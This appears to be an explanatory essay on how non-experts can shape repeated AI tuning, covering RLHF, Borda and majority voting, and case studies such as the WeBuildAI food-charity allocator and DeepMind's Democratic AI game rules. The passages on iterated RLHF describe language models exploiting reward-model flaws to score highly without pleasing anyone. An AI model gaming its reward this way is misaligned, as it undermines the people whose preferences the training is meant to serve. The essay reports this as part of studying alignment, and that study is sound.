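# How non-expert users can shape the repeated optimisation of AI models and their values

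## How AI models are tuned in rounds, and where ordinary people can take part

Developers improve AI models in rounds. They build a version, collect judgments of what it does, change it in response, and start again. The judgments can come from engineers, automatic tests or other AI models. They can also come from lay participants, people who use an AI system or live with its decisions but have never learned to build one. These include the users of a chatbot, the staff of a charity whose software decides where a delivery goes, and a sample of citizens answering a survey.

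Ordinary people can take part in a small way, by clicking the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer, or in a larger way, by voting on the rules the chatbot must follow. The effect of a click or vote on the model depends on how the developer uses it.

### One round of training

The best-known tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. It starts from a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first show the model many questions with good answers, until it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. The model then writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people mark which answer they prefer.

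Nobody can read every answer a model gives, so the developers use those marks to train another model, called the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for the kind of answer people preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

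How does a pile of "this one is better" marks become a number? The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 people in a hundred will choose A. Only the gap counts: scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73. Training runs this in reverse. The algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as they can. Chess players already know the idea, because the Elo rating system rests on the same formula, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes.

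The figure of 73 could come from a crowd in which everybody wavers and picks A about three times in four, or equally from one in which 73 people always pick A and 27 always pick B. Standard reward modelling assumes the first crowd. It treats conflicting choices as noise around one shared standard, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. This does little harm for spelling or arithmetic. But when people choose differently because they value different things, the 27 have lost a vote they weren't told about.

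One pass through these steps is seldom enough, because retraining changes the model's answers, while the reward model learned from the old ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how the language model drifts towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from, where its scores are least reliable, and ends up with habits that earn high scores without pleasing anyone. Developers limit this drift with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. They also run new rounds, in which people compare the new answers, the reward model learns from those comparisons, and tuning begins again.

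*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early example of tuning in rounds with real people. Participants asked an agent to build various kinds of towers, over 55,000 episodes. The researchers used human judgments of those episodes to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train the agent. They had people interact with the updated agent for another 66,000 episodes, added the new judgments to the old and trained again. The agent improved each time.

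Commercial developers also treat RLHF as a continuing process more than a single procedure, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But the "human feedback" they use mostly does not come from the public. In Lambert's account, professional workforces produce the comparisons behind the most popular language models. A typical contract with a data supplier runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and one costing around $500,000 counts as small. The workers follow long written instructions, and Lambert leaves open whether their choices reflect the instructions or their own values. AI models now supply some of the judgments too, but the leading developers do not disclose how many.

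### Where lay people can come in

People can take part in other ways besides comparing answers. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for points in the development of an AI system, from the decision to build it to its behaviour in use, where affected people could reasonably have a say. For most of these points, they find a match in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The table describes their stages in everyday terms.

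| Point of entry | What people could decide | How a group could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of goal | Whether to build the system at all, and which standards it must meet | Elect a short list of standards; take the median of the thresholds people propose |
| Data | Which mix of sources to use, what to leave out, how to label examples | Divide the dataset between types of source as one divides a budget; vote on labels |
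| Training settings | What kind of model to build and what it should optimise | Elect one option, or let groups veto the worst |
| Output comparisons | Which of two answers is better | Pairwise choices, which a reward model then merges |
| Written principles | Which values the model should follow | Elect a set of principles, as voters elect a committee |
| Choice between finished models | Whether a model is good enough to release | A group decision on whether it has met the agreed thresholds |
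| After release | Which sources and principles guide the running system | Agree general rules in advance, since nobody can hold a vote on every answer |

Two rows go slightly beyond the original scheme. Bachmann and colleagues treat release as a question about one finished system, but a developer with several candidates chooses between models at this stage. They also leave out the monitoring and maintenance of a released system, which they treat as matters for larger-scale governance. The list includes updates after release because a developer who retrains a live model on its users' reactions is repeating the same loop.

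This work maps possible mechanisms but doesn't test them. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) provides evidence that people have tried them. It notes participatory projects at every stage of development and draws on interviews with 18 people who run such projects. A recurring problem was that participants supply stories, context and objections, while training pipelines need data in a table. That probably explains much of the appeal of pairwise comparisons, which produce data in exactly the form the Bradley-Terry formula needs. They are cheap to collect and easy to use, but they leave out participants' reasons.

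Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues argue in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) that users contribute data but have little influence over how anyone defines or interprets the values the data are supposed to reveal. They propose letting people respond during ordinary use, when a model's behaviour seems wrong to them. In four workshops, 12 participants who used language models for research kept diaries of such moments and designed ways to respond, including sliders, maps of the model's assumptions and deliberately refusing to use the model for a task. With so few participants, all from the organisers' own academic networks, the study cannot show what the public wants, but it makes it plausible that some objections only come up in use, after the developer has finished asking for people's views.

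### An example: asking the public to choose the settings

In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked lay people how a model should be designed and tested, although training settings seem an unpromising place for non-experts to start. The model would predict whether a person in the United States has public health insurance, and the researchers described eight design decisions in plain language. Four concerned the model itself: which racial groups to keep in the training data, whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to handle income, and whether to prefer a simple model or a more complex one. The other four concerned how to test it. The model decisions allow 16,352 different models, and the researchers built all of them to see the effects of the popular choices.

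A total of 517 people answered at least one question. Most were visitors to a music website who had come there to guess which songs an AI had made. About half of them picked the same combination of racial groups out of 511 possible, the one that included everyone. They split almost evenly on which kind of error a fairness test should look for. The most popular model came close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and the most popular way of testing avoided shortcuts that specialists often take.

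That result is encouraging, but the second most popular answer to the question about racial groups was to train on white people's data only. Simson and colleagues suspect that their wording may have encouraged this answer, which is hardly reassuring, because any such exercise depends on how someone words the questions. Fewer than one in ten participants ticked "I don't understand" for any decision, but the study did not test in detail whether the rest had understood. The system was also hypothetical, so the answers did not affect anyone's insurance. The exercise ran only once, so participants could not examine the model they had chosen and reconsider.

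### Counting the answers

When people disagree, somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many judgments into one result. That choice can determine the outcome. Suppose five voters rank three options: three rank A first, then B, then C, and the other two rank B first, then C, then A.

A wins by majority, since three of the five voters rank A first and A beats B by three to two. Many people would think that settles it. Voting theorists call this intuition the majority criterion, under which a favourite shared by more than half the voters should win.

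In the Borda count, each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

| Option | Points from the three voters (A, B, C) | Points from the two voters (B, C, A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Now B wins. It is easy to find examples where different methods pick different winners from the same ballots, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. The two rules reward different things. B is nobody's last choice, while two of the five put A last. Borda rewards that broad acceptance, as Halpern and colleagues explain, and marks down options that some people love and others hate. Critics have long objected that this favours bland options.

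The result of a Borda count also depends on which options are listed. If C is taken off the list, A gets three points, B gets two, and A wins. C never had a chance of winning, but it stood directly below B on every ballot, so its presence gave B five extra points and A only three. Whoever draws up the options therefore has some power over the result without casting a vote. This matters for training too, because a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons behaves much like a Borda count, and a chatbot can write any number of slight variations on one answer.

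### What "convergent" and "explainable" can mean

A developer who invites the public to take part would like to be able to call the process convergent, meaning it settles somewhere, and explainable, meaning people can follow it. A process can achieve each of these in several different senses.

Engineers say a process has converged when the model stops changing. Wolf and colleagues came close to measuring this by running four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. But they used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so the preferences were consistent and never changed. It is hard to imagine an easier setting, yet the language model was still exploiting flaws in its reward model, slightly but persistently, after the fourth round.

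Convergence can also mean that participants' views move closer together, perhaps because they have talked. Showing this requires measuring their views at least twice. Half of Simson's participants made the same choice about racial groups, but they may well have agreed before the study.

It can also mean endorsement, where people see the finished model or rule and approve of it. None of these guarantees the others. A model may stop changing because the money has run out, even though everyone dislikes it. The two voters who ranked A last may accept A's victory because they think majority rule is fair, while still believing A is the worst option. People may agree on a principle but dislike the model that developers train on it. Endorsement seems the most valuable of these, but it is also the hardest to establish because someone has to go back to the participants with the result.

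Participants might expect an "explainable" process to show how their own input counted. The Borda table shows this completely, since any of the five voters can find their ballot in it and redo the sum. A reward model does not, because fitting one blends conflicting judgments into a single score and hides how the conflict was resolved. As a modest improvement, Simson and colleagues suggest that developers commit beforehand to a way of turning answers into decisions and explain it to participants.

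People may also want to know what the final rule is. A written list of principles meets this need because anyone can read it. But the list may not explain why the system gave a particular output to a particular person if nobody can trace how the model applies the principles. People do not always prioritise such explanations. In the pipeline study, the most common package of choices included the more complex model, although the description had explained that it would be harder to interpret.

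The nine cases below range from a food charity's rule for allocating donations to the feedback buttons in ChatGPT. The same four questions apply to each. What did people have to answer? How did the organisers combine the answers? Could participants see and understand the effect, in any of these senses of "explainable"? Did the process settle, in any of these senses of "convergent", on something participants endorse?

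## A food charity whose stakeholders each built a model that voted (WeBuildAI)

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food. A shop or school canteen with food near its expiry date calls the charity, and a staff dispatcher decides which food pantry, shelter or other organisation should have it. Volunteers see the job on an app, and one of them delivers the food. By 2019 the charity had rescued more than three million pounds of food. Dispatchers could have over 100 donations to place on a busy day, and they tended to choose whichever recipient was convenient or came to mind. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

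The charity wanted software that would recommend a recipient for each donation, both to save dispatchers' time and to spread the food more fairly. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so giving food to the nearest recipient keeps drives short but favours places with less need. Giving it to the neediest recipient may mean longer drives, which the charity must find volunteers to make. Deciding how much extra driving a fairer distribution is worth requires a value judgement, so Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved.

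Each participant has a separate model, built to rank recipients as that person would. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Participants spend several hours at the start, and their models can then vote on thousands of donations without them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had already described this kind of voting, using the public's answers to moral dilemmas about driverless cars. The charity had far fewer participants, but they knew the problem first-hand.

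### Building a model of each person

The researchers recruited 23 participants: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (a couple who took part together count as one). None had a background in programming, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, which is a serious gap in a study about how much need should count. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the food reached them, so the staff of recipient organisations represented them.

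The first step was to choose the factors. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had already studied what people around the charity considered fair. From that work the researchers took the considerations that came up most often and had reliable data behind them:

- the travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- how easily people in its neighbourhood can get fresh food
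- the neighbourhood's median income
- the neighbourhood's poverty rate
- the weeks since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it has had in three months
- whether the food is common, like bread, or less common, like meat

The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might indicate the clients' race, sex or age. So they had decided which considerations could count before any participant answered a question.

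In the first session, a web page showed each participant two made-up recipients and asked which should get the donation. Participants answered 40 to 50 of these questions in about an hour while thinking aloud. An algorithm then looked for the weights that best explained each person's answers. To score a recipient, the model multiplies each factor by the person's weight for it and adds up the results. It also allows for inconsistent answers, much as the Bradley-Terry model does, but with a slightly different curve. The researchers tried neural networks and other flexible methods, but the weighted sum predicted people's answers best and was the easiest to explain.

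In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by deciding how many points each factor should earn, then tried them on a few new pairs and adjusted them. One volunteer, who had favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models.

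Fifteen participants stayed for the third session, where they chose between the learned model and their written rule. They first answered 50 new questions as a test. A researcher then showed each participant both models as graphs, without revealing which was which, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rule.

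For the 14 people with test results, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers on average and the written rules 78%. Random guessing would get 50%. The learned models ranged from 56% to 94%, and the volunteer whose model scored 56% had written a rule that scored 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the learned models, because many participants had retrained them after writing their rules, when their views had changed. The 2017 paper had mentioned accuracy of roughly 90% for the food-rescue voters, which seems a little optimistic given these figures.

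### How the models voted

Lee and colleagues also asked how much each group's votes should count. All but one participant thought this should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The donors agreed that their own votes should count least, because they have no part in the process once the food leaves the building. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15% of the votes, while each of the six donors had less than 2%.

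To see how the vote works, suppose three possible recipients are each scored from 0 to 1 on only three factors: nearness, poverty and time since the last donation.

- Ash Pantry is close by, in a comfortable area, and had food last week (0.9, 0.2, 0.1).
- Birch Shelter is in between (0.7, 0.6, 0.5).
- Cedar Youth Club is far away, in a poor area, and has waited for months (0.2, 0.9, 0.8).

A dispatcher's model gives the three factors weights of 7, 1 and 2, a pantry manager's gives them 4, 4 and 2, and a volunteer's gives them 2, 5 and 3. The dispatcher's score for Ash is 7 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 6.7. The table gives all the invented scores, with Borda points in brackets.

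| Recipient | Dispatcher's model | Pantry manager's model | Volunteer's model | Total points | Total with group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash Pantry | 6.7 (2) | 4.6 (0) | 3.1 (0) | 2 | 92 |
| Birch Shelter | 6.5 (1) | 6.2 (2) | 5.9 (1) | 4 | 113 |
| Cedar Youth Club | 3.9 (0) | 6.0 (1) | 7.3 (2) | 3 | 62 |

Birch wins, although only one model puts it first. The count uses only the order of the scores, so the dispatcher's tiny preference for Ash over Birch makes the same one-point difference as the large gap between Birch and Cedar. The last column multiplies the points by 46 for the dispatcher, 24 for the manager and 19 for the volunteer. Birch still wins, but Ash overtakes Cedar, even though two of the three voters prefer Cedar to Ash.

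That order matters because the software gave the dispatcher a list of twelve recommendations and left the final choice to them. The screen highlighted any factor, such as a high poverty rate, on which a recipient ranked in the top 10%. It also showed each recipient's Borda score beside the highest possible score, and the average rank each group had given it. Participants had also seen graphs of their own model and of each group's average model. This is far more than people who rate chatbot answers see, although the screen did not show how any one person's model had voted.

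Seven participants wanted to see each group's first choice too, because the top twelve often contained nobody's favourite. This is expected with a Borda count, but it evidently surprised them. One staff member said she might use the group rankings to break a tie between similar recipients, but wouldn't base a decision on them alone. The stakeholders' influence therefore depended on how far a dispatcher chose to follow the list.

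It seems possible to rig such a vote, although Lee and colleagues think it virtually impossible because each model takes part in so many unpredictable decisions. If the manager of a small pantry built a model that gave extra points to small organisations, it would help that pantry nearly every time. Participants did disagree about whether to favour large or small organisations, but there is no sign that anyone was cheating.

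### Would the food have gone to different places?

The researchers ran all 23 models on 1,760 real donations from five months of 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' decisions. The least-served half of the recipient organisations received about 5% of the donations from the dispatchers and would have received about 20% from the models. Inequality on the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, would have fallen from 68 to 42. The models would also have sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%. Surprisingly, the median trip would have been shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15, so at least on these records the fairer distribution did not require extra driving.

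This shows that the dispatchers had been missing options that were better on both counts, but not that the voting was responsible. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. A single engineer using the same eight factors might have written a rule that did as well as the 23 models, but the researchers did not test such a rule. The trial was also a simulation, so recipients could not turn down food and volunteers could not ignore jobs. Deploying the software was still the next step when the study came out.

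### What taking part did to people's views

The interviews give better evidence that the effort was worthwhile. Every participant said that the charity's openness to different groups made them trust it and its algorithm more. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, four of them because they had learned how hard the decisions were. One volunteer had doubted that an algorithm could help, but came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how well the two models predicted his answers.

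The staff also discovered that they had been following different private rules, with some favouring mid-sized recipients and others large ones. The volunteers' models varied a great deal, though staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One employee wondered whether the charity had just been hearing from the people who complain.

Seeing other people's models could also reduce trust. One volunteer noticed that the staff, who had the most voting power, gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. These factors mattered most to her, so she trusted the charity less. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

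These findings come from a few people who gave hours of their time over a year and then talked to the researchers who built the system. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust those researchers. That is a sensible reason, but such trust would be hard to reproduce for a system with millions of users.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) later used models of 18 WeBuildAI stakeholders as realistic test data. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes, but does not implement, the same kind of vote for AI systems that many contributors assemble from separate parts.

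### Can a few weights stand for a person?

One objection is that nobody's sense of fairness is a sum of eight numbers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this because it compared simple weighted sums with language models, which can use a person's reasons as well as their choices. Unlike in the food study, where people judged individual allocations, participants saw two imagined versions of the whole American system for allocating donor hearts and chose the one with the better results. In one pair, the second version had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 95 fewer transplants and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged areas.

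They reason that people should choose the goals and a computer should work out how to achieve them. This has some merit, since someone choosing between two patients can't see the combined effect of thousands of such choices. But it doesn't accommodate people who think that some ways of choosing between patients are wrong regardless of the overall results.

The 26 respondents came from academic communities, so they don't represent the public or people waiting for a heart. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't finish. An algorithm picked each question to narrow down the person's weights as fast as possible, which took about 40 questions on average. The researchers averaged everyone's weights, trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting objective, and tested it on 2019 records.

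| Measure | Average weight | Current US policy | Policy trained on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically harder to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
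| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The new policy achieved 95% of what an allocator with perfect foresight could have, measured by the respondents' average weights, compared with 66% for the current policy. But giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life, a rule that requires no survey, reached 92%, so the elicited weights added about three percentage points.

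To test how well the weights described people's choices, each respondent answered ten more questions. The weighted sums predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% without the ones marked "too close to call". Thirteen respondents had also explained their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues used three language models to predict the same test answers from those explanations and the earlier answers. The weighted sums got 82.3% right for this group. The language models got between 64.6% and 73.1%, and no more than 79.2% when they were also given the person's weights.

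The simple model did only slightly better. Thirteen people answered ten questions each, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130. Two of the three language models were also small. Still, the result counts against the idea that people's choices are too complex for weights to capture, at least when each choice is presented as a table of six numbers.

Agreement looks quite different when people judge behaviour they can watch. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 21 people watched a computer-controlled character pick apples on a grid where it and three others each owned an orchard. They all judged whether the character was behaving respectfully in the same 50 scenes. Their agreement was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

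Their reasons differed even more. Participants used 12 features in total to define respect, and only one pair used the same set. One person cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier account of the same work, lists the features. Some depend on the order of events, such as whether the character cleared up rubbish before taking an apple, or entered a neighbour's orchard only after the neighbour had entered its own. A weighted sum can include such features only if a designer thought of them beforehand.

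This experiment also gives the best argument for one model per person. A single model trained on all 630 answers was right 48% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Separate models for each person, trained on just 30 answers each, reached 59%. Pooling the data lost the information in it because people used the same word to mean different things. In a second experiment, nine people judged dilemmas about driverless cars and agreed with each other more. There the pooled model did about as well as the individual ones, or better when the models had to work from images. It seems worth giving everyone their own model only when they disagree about values.

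### Do people's answers hold still?

A model of someone's preferences can only be as stable as those preferences. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports an experiment in which people decided which of two patients should have priority for treatment, over ten sessions with repeated questions. Models trained on answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The instability was linked most clearly to how difficult people found a comparison.

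Wavering does little harm if it is mainly between options people find almost equally good. The transplant study fits this explanation. When the researchers counted a prediction as wrong only if the model clearly favoured the option the person had rejected, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 91.2%. Random wavering should also partly cancel out across 23 voters, and Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because it works well with noisy rankings.

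But some of the changes in the food study weren't random. Participants said that comparing recipients felt emotional, because they pictured real organisations, while writing a rule felt more detached. One staff member's rule prioritised poverty and income, but her learned model, which was built from her case-by-case answers, prioritised travel time. She chose the learned model as more realistic, though she liked that the rule pushed her beyond day-to-day thinking. If the researchers had used only one method, they would have recorded only one of these two sets of values. A method could shift every participant's values in the same direction, and voting would not cancel that out.

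A man from a recipient organisation chose his written rule instead, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and his learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own answers to individual cases. He picked the worse model by the usual measure, but that measure counts his answers as correct.

The third session matters so much because the researchers used it to show people their inconsistencies and let them decide what to keep. The objection that people are inconsistent is correct, and it would be damaging if the researchers had collected only one batch of answers.

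Blair and colleagues built this kind of reflection into a conversation. After a participant had judged a few scenes, a language model guessed at their reasons and suggested other reasons they might consider. The participant replied and could revise their judgments, and the system then presented a scene it was uncertain about. A language model given the whole conversation predicted later judgments with 68% accuracy in the orchard and 65% in the driving dilemmas, compared with 59% and 53% for a version without the reflective part. Some of that gain may come from having more of the participant's words.

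Many participants began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and ended with a more complicated one. Several said the system's suggestions had changed their minds. It is hard to tell whether the system was helping them discover values they already held or giving them new ones. A developer with a stake in their answers could easily abuse such a tool.

People may change their minds after the sessions end, but their models will keep voting as before. Lee and colleagues planned to explore a version that people could join or update at any time. Even then, voting would give them no way to persuade each other. In *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 18 people with no background in AI each chose the fairness measures they preferred for a credit-rating model, then met in teams to negotiate a shared choice. The volunteer who found that the charity's staff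 cared less about poverty than she did had no such meeting, but she hoped the staff would notice the difference on the screen and reconsider.

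## An economic rule trained to win players' votes (Democratic AI)

Models of people voted on each donation at the food charity, but in an experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, such models voted about 20 million times on a rule for sharing out money while an algorithm was still designing it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) wanted a rule that most people would vote for. They had the algorithm maximise votes because they did not want to decide for themselves what a fair rule looks like.

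### The investment game

Four strangers play online for real money. In every round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared pot and keeps the rest. The pot grows by 60%, and a "referee" divides it among the four.

The group gains whenever someone contributes, because each coin put in the pot becomes 1.6 coins. But if the referee splits the pot equally, the contributor gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. Economists call this free riding.

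The AI had to design the referee's rule, which was tested against three simple rules that represent familiar positions in political philosophy. In the formulas, c is a player's contribution, e is the amount that player started with, C is the total of all players' contributions, and P is the sum of c/e over all four players.

- **Strict egalitarian:** payout = 1.6 × C / 4. Everyone gets the same.
- **Libertarian:** payout = 1.6 × c. Players get back their own contribution plus its growth.
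- **Liberal egalitarian:** payout = 1.6 × C × (c/e) / P. What counts is the fraction of their coins that players gave, so giving 2 coins out of 4 earns as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose the players contribute 11 coins between them, which grow to 17.6.

| Player | Starts with | Puts in | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, gives half | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
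| Poor, gives everything | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Poor, gives half | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Poor, gives nothing | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the equal split, the free rider finishes with 8.4 coins and the player who gave everything finishes with 4.4. Unsurprisingly, when 756 people played the game, contributions under this rule fell from round to round. They rose under the libertarian rule, which removes the temptation to free-ride but leaves the rich player well ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player didn't, and gave less when the others were poorer. This affects everyone because the rich player has the most to contribute.

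### Training on simulated voters

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than anyone could pay people to play, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players. They used the recorded games of about 4,000 earlier participants, who had played under various rules and starting amounts. Each network predicted how many coins one player would contribute next, based on what all four players had contributed and received so far.

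The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the early games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much a referee had paid them relative to their starting coins. The researchers turned this into a formula with the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a player votes for referee A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.4(a − b))

Here e is the constant 2.718, and a and b are the player's total payouts under each referee, divided by the player's starting coins. If a player starts with 4 coins and receives 4 more coins over the whole game from A than from B, the difference is 1 and the probability is 80%. To reach the same probability with the rich player, A would have to pay 10 coins more than B. Winning a poor player's vote therefore takes fewer coins, so an algorithm that uses coins to win votes already has an incentive to favour poor players.

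The rule was another small neural network. It took in the players' starting coins and contributions for the current round and returned four shares of the pot. Training used pairs of simulated games, one under this rule and one under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the hand-written rules. The simulated players voted between the two rules, and the training algorithm adjusted the network to win more votes. It made 10,000 adjustments, using 1,024 games for each.

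The researchers then tested the rule on new people, added those games to their data and retrained the simulated players. They repeated this process several times to produce the rule in the published results.

### How real people voted

More than 3,000 people compared the final rule with one of the three simple rules. They played ten practice rounds with an equal split, then ten rounds under each of the two rules, which were presented as referees A and B. Nobody told them how either referee worked or that an AI had designed one of them. They then voted on which should referee four more paid rounds. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's four votes, so every vote changed the odds and nobody could gain by voting for the referee they liked less.

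| Rival to the AI's rule | Players | Share who voted for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | about 1,750 | 54% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

These votes are better evidence of endorsement than most surveys, because people had played under both rules and had money at stake in the choice. But they only show which of two rules people preferred. The liberal egalitarian rule, which can be written in one line, came close to the AI's rule in votes and got slightly more in the two most unequal kinds of group.

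The human referees were 61 former players who earned £2 for every vote they won. They had practised on three simulated games, while the AI's rule had been trained on about ten million. Koster and colleagues think a lifetime of dealing with fair and unfair people makes up for some of this difference, and the referees could also remember earlier rounds, which the AI's rule could not. The comparison still seems to test what people can do after an hour's training more than what they could devise given time. The referees based their payouts too little on what players had contributed, and in particular gave too little to poor players who had put in most of what they had.

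The AI's rule was close to liberal egalitarian because it paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which reduced the advantage of starting rich. But it was much harsher on free riders, returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The rule doesn't belong to any one political camp, since it compensates people for bad luck and also punishes them for holding back.

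Afterwards, players answered seven questions about the two referees. The best predictor of someone's vote was which referee they thought would make them better off, according to the preprint by Koster and colleagues. Judgements about fairness and cooperation also predicted votes, but less strongly. So the algorithm was maximising something closer to players' satisfaction with their own gains than to their considered views about justice.

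### From a readable map to a rule people could be told

Koster and colleagues deliberately made the rule's payouts depend only on the current round, which let them draw the rule as a map. One axis shows the fraction of the rich player's coins that they gave, the other shows the average fraction the poorer players gave, and the colour shows the rich player's share of the pot. A specialist can read the whole policy from the map, except how it treats differences among the three poorer players.

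The map let researchers understand the rule. Players never saw the map and had to work out the rule from their payouts. They still rated the rule as more "transparent or predictable" than the equal split, which is extremely predictable. Perhaps they rated the rule highly because they liked it, in which case the rating is weak evidence that they understood it.

A later study addressed this by explaining a rule to the people playing under it. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a trust game in which a manager hands out flowers from a field that holds at most 200. Each of four players decides how much of their allocation to keep as earnings and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the field can't recover if it empties. This time the researchers trained the manager to maximise the players' total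 earnings instead of their votes, and gave it a memory.

Their simple comparison rules were mixtures of an equal split and a split in proportion to what each player had last returned:

allocation = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c/C

where R is the number of flowers in the field, c is what the player last returned, and C is what all four returned. With w = 1 everyone gets the same, and people took advantage: only 5% of those games reached round 40 with the field intact. With w = 0 a player who returned nothing once got nothing ever again. Of those games, 60% lasted, but never with all four players still receiving flowers.

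The AI manager kept 65% of its games going, more than half of them with all four players. When players returned too little, it cut them off, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It was strict when the field was low and shared more equally when the field was full.

The researchers tried to capture that last habit in a formula by letting w depend on the size of the field. They tested about a hundred versions on simulated players, and the best was w = (R/200)^22. The large exponent keeps the rule close to proportional until the field is nearly full. At 150 flowers w is about 0.002, at 180 about 0.1, at 190 about 0.32, and at 200 exactly 1. Players didn't need the formula, because their instructions said that the manager would give flowers to everyone when there were plenty and favour those who had returned the most when there were few.

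With 40 groups playing under each manager, players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the AI, and the money was spread more evenly. The researchers then retrained the AI on the new games and compared the two again, with 80 groups under each. Players earned more in total under the retrained AI, but they rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. They were also more willing to play under the simple rule again.

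This is the most useful result in either study for anyone who wants a process that lay people can follow. People reduced what an opaque model had learned to two sentences, and little was lost. The result also shows that a rule can make people richer without being their favourite.

Koster and colleagues explained how the simple rule worked, but told players under the AI only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The simple rule was also more equal. Either difference could account for the ratings, so the study doesn't show that people like a rule better because they understand it. Each group also rated only the manager it had played with, so nobody chose between the two.

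### A minority of one

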